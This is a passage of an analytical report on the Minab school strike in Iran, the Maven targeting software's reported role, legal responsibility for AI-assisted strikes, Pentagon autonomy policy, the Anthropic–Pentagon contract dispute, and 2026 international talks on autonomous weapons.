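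The Pentagon had still not published its report on the Iran school strike in late November. Officials told Bloomberg in October that the investigation had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. *Pentagon Limits Congressional Oversight of Iran War* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, relays American reports that officials have also restricted information to government watchdogs. A resolution to impeach Hegseth includes the school strike. The House voted 211 to 204 in November to send it to a committee, which stalled the effort, according to Al-Aqidi's *New US Congress must demand a clear strategy on Iran*.

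### What is known about AI's part

Staff entered the Minab site, still wrongly classified, into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Bloomberg's sources say Maven helped cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to several minutes. They also say some Central Command staff relied on it too much because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this.

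Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. If the contract did not require Maven to check the age of a record, the software may have worked as the contract specified, even though the staff lacked a safeguard that some of them thought they had.

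The public evidence does not show that AI selected the school, or that a language model had any part in choosing it. It is unclear whether an algorithm or an officer put the site on the first-day list, whether the screen showed how old the record was, or how long anyone spent on the file. The site was misclassified in the database before it was targeted, and a human staff working from the same database could have made the same mistake, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed. Over-reliance on AI is one reported contributing factor, alongside old data, ignored warnings, haste and missing reviewers, but how much it contributed is unknown.

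Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Skipping such a check will now be harder to excuse, though this doesn't prove that one was available in February.

### Barisha and Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, describes an earlier strike in which Maven had a more direct role. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. Drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, Shabibi writes that the software detected their vehicle after human observers had missed it. The ground commander then called in an attack. Two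 of the men died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and a person mistakenly judged, in the middle of a raid, that the men in it were a threat. But the commander could not have attacked the vehicle if nobody had noticed it. A tester who counted only wrong labels would score the detection as a success, although it contributed to two men's deaths.

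Shabibi argues more broadly that civilian harm in Somalia rose when Maven was introduced there, and that there is no evidence it made targeting more accurate. Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an air base that American special forces used. The Intercept published the same study under a blunter title, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The argument has to rely on the timing of Maven's arrival and the rise in harm, because information about which American strikes used Maven is classified.

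Timing is weak evidence here because other things changed in the same period. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, including the requirement of near-certainty that no civilians would be hurt. By its own count, the US military carried out 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. If the average harm per strike stayed the same, 63 strikes would harm 80 per cent more people than 35. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, which suggests that the rules there were loose with or without AI. People had also made serious errors before Maven arrived, including a strike in September 2016 that killed up to 22 friendly troops.

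Dividing the harm by the number of strikes doesn't solve the problem if the kind of strike changed as well. In this invented example, software makes both planned and hurried strikes safer:

| | Planned strikes | Civilians harmed in each | Hurried strikes | Civilians harmed in each | Total harmed | Average per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 0.2 | 10 | 1.0 | 18 | 0.36 |
| After | 40 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.8 | 52 | 0.52 |

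Total harm nearly triples and average harm per strike rises by almost half, although each kind of strike has become less dangerous. A defender of the software could point to the lower figure for each kind, and a critic could answer that the software made 50 extra hurried strikes possible. The critic has the better argument if that is true, because the people those strikes harmed would otherwise have been safe. But the software is not to blame for the extra strikes if they came from the looser rules.

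Evidence that AI reduces harm is no better. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine says AI "may quickly compare collected target data from multiple platforms" to confirm that the data is true, but this is only an expectation. Maven's new checks reportedly caught anomalies, which is closer to a result, but the public doesn't know how many there were or whether any of the targets was a civilian site.

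The Somalia study refutes any claim that the public record shows Maven protecting civilians, but it does not establish that Maven caused more deaths. The Pentagon could resolve much of the uncertainty about Maven's effect on civilians by comparing units that received it early with units that worked without it at the same time, under the same rules and on similar targets.

### Who answers in law

Under a 1907 Hague treaty, to which the United States is a party, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I repeats the rule. The state is responsible whether the violation began with an analyst, a general or a program they used. A state that breaks the law must stop, ensure that the violation isn't repeated and repair the harm. The UN mission called on the United States to do all three, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission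 on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

If a state's forces take all feasible precautions and still kill civilians through a reasonable mistake, they have probably broken no rule, and the state is probably not liable. The dispute over Minab is therefore mainly about whether American forces did enough to verify the target. Amnesty International (2026) argues that they failed to take feasible precautions, and the Washington director of Human Rights Watch (2026) said the strike was not "a blameless mistake". The evidence of an uncorrected record and ignored warnings strongly supports both claims, unless the Pentagon's unpublished report contradicts it.

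Enforcing the rule is much harder. Foreign courts generally can't try a state for what its armed forces do, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent. Iran sued the United States there over the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. The two governments settled in 1996, and Washington paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. The United States has since withdrawn from the friendship treaty on which Iran based that case, so it no longer applies. Sputnik carried a report in November that Iran had begun legal action over Minab.

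A commander who orders an unlawful attack can be guilty of a war crime if she has the required knowledge or intent. She can also be liable for crimes by her subordinates if prosecutors show that she had effective control over them, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This second kind of liability is hard to apply to software, because a program isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. If no person under her command committed one, she can't be liable for failing to prevent or punish it. She may still be directly responsible if she knows that a tool nominates schools as targets and keeps approving its list.

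The April doctrine makes commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use. A commander therefore can't escape responsibility within the chain of command by blaming Maven, but a criminal court would still need proof of the commander's knowledge or intent.

**The operator.** The crew who launched the missiles presumably received coordinates and a description of a military site. An honest mistake of fact is normally a defence if it means the person lacked criminal intent. An operator who sees children in a playground on her own screen and fires anyway has no such defence, even if she was ordered to fire.

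An engineer who helped develop the system could in theory be guilty of assisting a war crime, but usually only if he knew his work would help someone commit it. A bug alone would not make him guilty. Civil claims against developers are also difficult in the United States, where courts have often protected contractors who built equipment to the government's precise specifications and warned it of dangers they knew about. A company that hid a known defect would have a weaker defense.

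International courts are unlikely to fill the gaps. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could act on Minab only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral. Stewart and Ali quote the UN human rights office as saying that the forces that carried out the attack must investigate it. That is the normal rule, but it leaves the first investigation to those with the most reason to avoid an embarrassing finding.

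### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that autonomous weapons could kill people without anyone being responsible. In the best-known version of this argument, published in 2007, Robert Sparrow held that a person can fairly be blamed for a death only if she could foresee or control what caused it. The programmer can't predict what a learning system will do in a new situation, the commander doesn't control which target it picks, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because those who fight a war owe it to the people they kill to ensure that someone can answer for each death.

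Under international law, the usual view, that the state remains responsible whichever component failed, is largely right. A government can't escape liability by blaming a neural network, and victims' families don't have to find out which line of code was wrong.

Compensation from a state doesn't identify anyone who behaved badly, and it may not make the next officer more careful. A parent in Minab who wants to know who decided to hit the school would not be satisfied with the answer "the United States". State responsibility also has little practical effect if the state withholds the evidence and no court can hear the case.

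The gap in individual responsibility is also older than AI. After the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, which involved no autonomous weapon, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime. It said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Criminal law allows for deaths that result from human or mechanical error.

The responsibility gap is also narrower than Sparrow's argument suggests when the software only recommends targets. Someone chose to field Maven without a check for old records, and someone decided that the civilian-harm team did not need to see the list. These people could foresee some of the consequences and had control over their own choices. Military law can hold people liable for such conduct without proof of intent. In the American armed forces, for example, neglect is enough for a charge of dereliction of duty. Investigators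 should therefore look for the person whose job was to prevent this kind of error, since there may be no single person who caused the strike.

### Why intent is hard to prove

In Minab, knowledge of the error was spread across many people. The analyst who noticed changes at the site in 2019 may not have known that anyone would attack it. The officers who received warnings knew that some records were old, but perhaps not that this one was. The staff using Maven knew that the site was on the list and thought the software would flag any problem. The commander may have known only that the file had passed review. If all of this is right, the United States had the information it needed to avoid the strike, but no single person had all of it, and a criminal court can't convict one person based on the combined knowledge of several.

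The mission concluded that "the US" had directed the strikes while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". This may be a fair judgement about a state, but to convict an officer, prosecutors would have to prove that the officer was personally aware of that risk.

Prosecutors would also have to choose which crime to charge. A charge of deliberately attacking civilians usually requires proof that the accused knew who was there. The mission instead chose indiscriminate attack, which normally means an attack that isn't aimed at a specific military objective. A precise missile aimed at one building is an unusual example, so lawyers are likely to dispute the label. Recklessness may be enough in one court but not in another. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it in the *Galić* case, while the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

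A long target list makes recklessness harder still to judge. Suppose a commander approves 1,000 targets and knows that each has a 1 in 200 chance of having become a civilian site. For any one target she can honestly say that she was 99.5 per cent sure. Over the whole list, she should expect about five civilian sites, and the chance that there is at least one is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or more than 99 per cent. The targeting rules apply to each attack, which favours her. But she also knew that approving the list without further checks would almost certainly mean attacking civilians somewhere. If a two-minute check of each target would have found most of the errors, her confidence in the average file is a poor excuse. A court has yet to decide a case like this.

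### The records an investigator needs

Many of the open questions about Minab are factual, and ordinary records could answer them.

| Record | What it would help establish about Minab |
|---|---|
| Every data source, with its date and origin | Which records still listed the site as military |
| Analysts' notes and warnings, including those in other systems | Whether the 2019 observations reached anyone preparing targets |
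| Software and model versions, with their settings | Whether Maven could have flagged an old record at the time |
| Exact inputs and outputs | Whether an algorithm or an officer ranked the site for the first day |
| Options shown and options discarded | Whether anyone could have chosen an hour when the school was empty |
| Changes made, with names and times | Who moved the site between lists, and why |
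| Time spent, and which documents each reviewer opened | Whether anyone looked at a recent image |
| What each approver was told | Who assumed that somebody else had checked |
| Launch and impact times | Whether there was time to stop the second missile |
| Damage assessments and later corrections | When staff recognised the error, and whether they rechecked similar targets |

The software should write these records automatically as the work happens, since people reconstruct their reasons badly after a disaster. It should save the outputs as well as the inputs, because a language model may give a different answer when an investigator runs the same question again. An explanation the model writes afterwards cannot replace these records, because it may not describe how the model reached the original answer.

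Time logs also need careful reading, because an officer may have looked at a file for only one of the ten minutes it was open. They are better evidence of what she did not review, since she cannot have studied an image she never opened.

Armed forces should make such records even if they object that the records reveal secret sources and would help an enemy who stole them. That concern is a good reason to encrypt the records and limit access to investigators with security clearance. The records should also be held by someone outside the command that carried out the strike and the company that built the software, since both may want to change them.

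Even complete records don't help outsiders if the force can withhold the findings indefinitely. The Straits Times reports that a House bill would require the Pentagon to give a congressional committee the final Minab report within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon could avoid that deadline by never declaring the investigation complete. A deadline that ran from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid.

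## Rules in force and rules proposed

The treaties on targeting don't mention software. A duty to keep such records, or to have a person check the targets a program nominates, would have to come from a defence ministry's own policy, a national law, a supplier's contract or a new treaty. In 2026 governments, companies and campaigners fought over all four.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It binds Pentagon staff, but it is policy rather than law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it, and a family whose home was destroyed probably could not sue over a breach.

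The directive's central standard is that weapons must be designed to let the people who use them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats have defended the vagueness at the UN by arguing that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. They have a point, since a ship's crew facing six incoming missiles can't study each one, while a staff planning to bomb a warehouse can usually take an hour. But the same flexibility makes a breach almost impossible to prove, because an inspector who finds that an approver had 86 seconds per target has no set figure to compare that with.

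The directive is more specific about procedure. Unless exempt, a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself needs approval from senior officials before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. Reviewers check, for example, that testing was realistic and that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish an attack within the intended time and area. Exemptions include human-supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

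Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 edition of the directive, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and doesn't cover early research, according to Breaking Defense. He called the changes since the original 2012 edition relatively minor and said the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. These descriptions are compatible because the directive specifies who must approve an autonomous weapon but leaves those officials free to approve almost anything lawful.

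### Software that picks targets for a person to approve

Whether the directive applies to a system that selects a target but leaves the trigger to a person depends on how engineers have packaged the software. The Department of Defense applies it to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions capable of automated target selection. A semi-autonomous weapon is one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The same launcher in the valley could fall under three different sets of requirements:

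| System | Category | What the directive requires |
|---|---|---|
| A munition that circles the valley and attacks any launcher it finds | Autonomous weapon | Design standard, testing, training and senior review |
| An armed drone whose own software finds the launcher and waits for its operator's click | Semi-autonomous weapon | Design standard, testing and training, but no senior review |
| A program at headquarters that recommends the launcher, after which an officer orders a separate gun to fire | Probably not a weapon system | Probably nothing |

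The drone's software and the headquarters program might run the same code and make the same mistake, but the drone gets more scrutiny because its software is built into a weapon.

The middle row also depends on what "selected by an operator" means. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon find, identify and prioritise possible targets and present them to the operator, provided the operator keeps control of the decision to select one for attack. If the drone's software picks one vehicle out of 3,000 and the operator clicks "approve", this wording favours treating the operator as having selected the target, although the software arguably did. On that reading, the click formally counts as selection however little the operator knew when making it.

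Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update and that nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means. A simple update would apply the testing and training requirements to any software that nominates targets or assigns weapons to them, whether or not it is part of a weapon.

### The revised targeting doctrine

Software that only recommends targets falls more naturally under joint targeting doctrine, the official guide to how American forces choose what to attack. Commanders are expected to follow doctrine unless exceptional circumstances justify departing from it. The Pentagon approved a revised edition in April 2026 without announcing it. The new edition isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't published it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the new edition, and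 outsiders know about it from their story, which NDTV carried.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes today's systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It predicts that AI will come to initiate actions while people monitor them. It also says future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of the fighting and opponents' improvements to their own AI.

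The same document warns that forces must avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation doesn't replace human thinking. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, which call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't provide any.

The quoted passages support a more cautious reading than Bloomberg's, which takes the revision as the clearest sign yet that the Pentagon means to remove people from life-and-death decisions. "May require" is a forecast, and a chapter about the future doesn't authorise anyone to field such a system now. Still, staff colleges teach from doctrine and officers write requirements from it, so an expectation stated in doctrine can lead to a purchase order a few years later.

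Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This doesn't contradict the doctrine chapter, which describes the future rather than current practice. But the official's statement doesn't define "critical", so it may not cover choosing which sources to trust or which options to display.

### The June memorandum and the overdue directive

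In early June 2026, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

The Pentagon missed the deadline, at least publicly. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, an Indian news agency's summary of a Washington Post investigation, reported that the revised directive had not appeared by late September. There was still no public sign of it by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest known version. A reviewer should check for a newer version before relying on the details above, especially the exemptions from senior review, which the Pentagon could widen without changing the phrase about human judgment.

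### What Congress might add

Congress could turn parts of this policy into law, and the Pentagon couldn't then waive them by itself. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies but would also write the directive's standard and review process into law.

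The draft lists what "appropriate levels of human judgment" would require. Operators would need to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would also have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

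The record-keeping provision would help most in a case like Minab, because investigators could see why a site was on the list. The repository could help before a disaster, if an analyst who found one outdated school record could report it as a near miss and prompt a search for others. Both depend on people to do the checking. The committee would have the Pentagon's independent testing office confirm that systems work against opponents who adapt, but the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds the same year.

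The draft would categorically forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It doesn't forbid AI in nuclear targeting, but a separate bill proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

Democrats wrote most of the language, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, which was a good sign for its chances. But the draft has no legal force until both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it, and in early December it was still unclear whether the provisions would become law. The Arms Control Association's account also does not make clear whether the human-judgment requirements cover software that only makes recommendations, so the final definitions will matter as much as the main requirements.

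### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a new headquarters to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. A four-star officer will lead it, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The United States has 11 combatant commands and last created one in 2019. The Senate committee's draft had already proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems.

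The Pentagon has not yet established the Autonomous Warfare Command, because a new combatant command needs authority from Congress. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November that sets out the schedule, and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Officials were to consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December and send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. They want the command to reach an initial working capability by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass legislation.

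The command's approved mission is to build affordable unmanned forces quickly and in large numbers. It concerns drones more than targeting software, and the mission statement that Vincent quotes doesn't mention human judgment or the law of war. That omission isn't alarming in itself. But the command will want many new autonomous systems approved quickly, and under Directive 3000.09 a few senior officials, who may be short of time, must review each one. If the number of systems grows tenfold and the number of reviewers doesn't, the reviews could become as hurried as the approval of targets.

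### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Contracts became a third source of rules when Anthropic refused to lift two limits on the Pentagon's use of its model Claude, which answered users' questions in Maven. An AFP report in Newsmax describes the limits as bans on fully automated strikes and on tracking American citizens.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, maintains that AI isn't yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons", and the company holds that a human should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon said it wanted Claude for all lawful purposes. Its January strategy had told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Officials denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, but objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out.

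If both sides were sincere, they agreed about what Claude should do that month but disagreed about who could change it. Under a clause that allows "any lawful use", the permitted uses change with the law and Pentagon policy, while a fixed limit in the contract would stay the same. By April, the Pentagon anticipated completely autonomous systems in its own doctrine.

In late February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of military contracts. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California suspended the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington let a designation under a separate law stand until it could hear the case. Also in April, AFP reported that Google, xAI and OpenAI were candidates to replace Claude in Maven. In late June, however, Bloomberg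 still described Anthropic as a supplier to the Pentagon's classified networks. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has replaced Claude since then, or how the dispute now stands.

### Should suppliers set limits?

A supplier usually knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. Aircraft makers publish a maximum altitude and engine makers specify a fuel, and nobody thinks this usurps the air force's authority. A company's claim that its language model is too unreliable to choose targets alone is similar. The Pentagon could test the claim, and if the tests showed the company was wrong, the reason for the limit would go away. A company is also free not to sell, and that freedom matters more while the government's own standard consists of one undefined adjective.

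Limits based on a company's moral views are harder to defend as a way of governing an army. Voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president. A commander can't depend on software whose maker might decide mid-battle that a use breaks the terms. Companies could also impose bad limits as easily as good ones, for example to protect a foreign customer. These objections are strong against a supplier that can shut off its software or judges individual operations. They are weaker against limits both sides agree on before the contract begins, because the Pentagon can read those limits and buy elsewhere.

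Contractual limits may achieve little in practice. After Google left Project Maven in 2018, Palantir built something much larger. A supplier may be unable to see how people use its model on a classified network, so it has to trust the customer to report a breach. Anthropic's limit on automated strikes also doesn't cover most of the work described so far. According to IANS, the Post reported that American forces used the company's chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If a person approved each strike, those strikes would not have been fully automated.

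Suppliers can reasonably refuse uses for which their own tests show the product is unsafe, and should hand over the test results when they refuse. The limits that protect civilians should come from law, which applies to every supplier, including a competitor that takes over the contract.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed such a law for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has drafted elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint, the draft's key phrase is "context appropriate human judgment and control". The report adds that Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules because they think existing law suffices.

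When the group met for its last session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. It combined prohibitions on some weapons with regulation of the rest. The session ended in early September with nearly 15 hours of revisions on the final day, behind closed doors. According to the Post's sources and documents, as IANS relays them, the American and Russian delegations removed:

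- a requirement that the weapons operate predictably and reliably;
- a requirement that ethical considerations play a part in their use;
- a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

Human Rights Watch separately reported that the final text had lost its references to explainability, traceability, design and development. That is reasonable corroboration that the text became weaker, although the group campaigns for a treaty. The American, Russian and UN offices that the Post contacted didn't reply, so the two governments' reasons for each deletion aren't public. A defender could say that no weapon is fully predictable, and that requiring predictability might outlaw systems that are more accurate than the ones they replace. Deleting the human review of AI-identified targets is harder to justify, since the Pentagon says its people already do this. One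 possible reason is that a government may not want a treaty to require it to continue its current practice.

According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the September text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that can't comply. By then 76 states wanted to move to negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, a majority of its members.

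### The November review conference

The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision even if a majority supports it. Before the review conference of 16 to 20 November, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, asked states to support a mandate to negotiate a protocol. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording changed during the final night. His conclusions reflect that he writes for a group that wants a treaty, but his account of the drafts is detailed.

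A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support early in the week. By Friday night its supporters had scaled it back to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text on screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

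The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Løvold calls the process non-committal and says it gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules in the CCW.

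The change of verb probably matters less than he suggests. The UN General Assembly also used "elaborate" when it set up the committee that produced the binding 2024 convention on cybercrime. The loss of the noun is more serious, because that committee was told to write a convention, while this one may finish with voluntary guidelines. The new mandate goes further than the old one, under which the experts could only formulate elements of an instrument. But the states that shortened the September text still have the same interests, and in 2028 they can block a binding protocol in the same way.

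Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. States tired of the CCW negotiated the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions this way, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind Germany and perhaps Britain and complicate their coalitions with American forces, but it wouldn't bind the countries building most of the systems.

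The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference hadn't agreed to negotiate a binding instrument. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the development and use of all others. These rules would ban a drone that searches a town for fighters but could allow an autonomous missile-defence battery. The Red Cross noted that 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had in October backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Such resolutions aren't binding, but this one shows that the demand for a treaty extends beyond a few campaigners.

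### Talks on military AI more broadly

The General Assembly also discusses military AI separately from autonomous weapons. Its resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, for which Human Rights Watch prepared recommendations to states. Decision-support software falls within the scope of this discussion, but informal exchanges do not produce rules.

The same is true of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where support fell as the texts moved from principles towards implementation. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, but only 35 of 85 participants signed the next document, "Pathways to Action". Neither the United States nor China signed it. CIGI dates this document to 2025, but the summit took place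 in Spain in February 2026.

Most texts that clearly cover software that only recommends targets are voluntary or general, and most of the more specific texts leave it out.

| Text | Legal force | Does it cover software that only recommends? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Binds its parties | Indirectly, through the duties of the people who use it |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binds the Pentagon as policy | Only if the software is part of a weapon system |
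| April 2026 targeting doctrine | Official guidance, unpublished | Yes |
| Senate committee's draft | None unless enacted | Unclear |
| CCW experts' report, September 2026 | None | Not directly, since the clause on reviewing AI-identified targets is gone |
| Resolution 80/58 and the June exchanges | None | Yes, as a subject for discussion |
| REAIM documents | None | Yes, in general terms |

### Comparing the proposals

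| Proposal | What would change in practice | How someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on existing law | Nothing on paper | Investigations after strikes, usually by the attacker |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | No unpredictable weapons or weapons that target people; approval screens stay as they are | Weapons tests, export records, wreckage |
| Binding limits on decision support | A person examines the evidence for each target the software nominates, and the force keeps records | Logs and random audits |
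| Ban on some uses of LLM agents | Agents may not merge targeting data or run a battle, but may do logistics | Inspection of the software itself |

Critics underrate the case for relying on existing law. The main legal charge over Minab is that American forces didn't do enough to verify the target, and Article 57 and customary law already require verification. A new treaty wouldn't have provided the information that the site was a school. Existing law also applies to every tool, so it doesn't go out of date when technology changes.

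Existing law lets each attacker decide how much checking to do and then usually lets the attacker investigate itself, which weakens the argument that the present rules suffice. Someone who holds that view should therefore welcome a duty to keep records, because it would make the present rules enforceable without further limiting attacks. Opposing both this duty and new limits is harder to justify than opposing new limits alone.

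A treaty on autonomous weapons would address a different danger. It could stop a force from releasing drones that hunt people by pattern of life, which would be a large gain. It wouldn't cover a headquarters where a person approves every recommendation, and it might encourage forces to keep a token approver so their systems fall outside the treaty's definition. Inspection would also be hard, because the same drone could be legal or illegal depending on one software setting. Inspectors would need the logs to tell whether somebody approved the target, since wreckage can show only what the weapon was able to do.

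Binding limits on decision support would reach more of the software now in use. The provision that Russia and the United States reportedly deleted in September is a good example. To comply with it, reviewers spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would need about 167 hours, or 21 people working an eight-hour shift, which a force able to strike 1,000 targets in a day can supply. Ten minutes is too long for a launcher that will drive away in four, so the rule would need an exception for urgent threats, and forces would be tempted to call everything urgent. Requiring them to record the reason for each exception would let an auditor check whether they were doing so.

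A reviewer could also comply with a duty to review targets without examining them, by opening a file, waiting ten minutes and clicking. To catch this, auditors would have to re-examine samples of approved files and plant errors in exercises. A government could leave that work to its own inspectors with security clearance. Rival states are unlikely to let each other read their target files, so international checks would probably begin with published totals, such as the number of nominations, refusals and exceptions. Outsiders would have to take those totals largely on trust.

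The narrowest proposal is to ban LLM agents from merging data and managing battles where lives are at stake. Davidovic thinks such uses can't be justified for the foreseeable future, but she considers a ban unrealistic. She also argues that these uses conflict with the human judgment and control that the CCW and REAIM processes already call for. If she is right, a state that endorses that language has a reason to keep agents out of these tasks even without a ban. A government could answer that the CCW text concerns weapons, and that an agent sorting radar reports two steps earlier in the kill chain is not a weapon.

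A ban on agents would be the hardest of these proposals to verify. Satellites can't detect agents, so inspectors would have to determine whether a model or fixed code chooses the next step. Suppliers could also relabel an agent or divide it into several programs that each do one permitted thing. A domestic rule is more likely to work because a government can inspect what it buys. The government could require ordinary code to fix the sources, the area and the points at which the system must stop for a person, then test whether the model can bypass those limits. This would forbid the open-ended agents that worry Davidovic without requiring an agreed definition of an agent.
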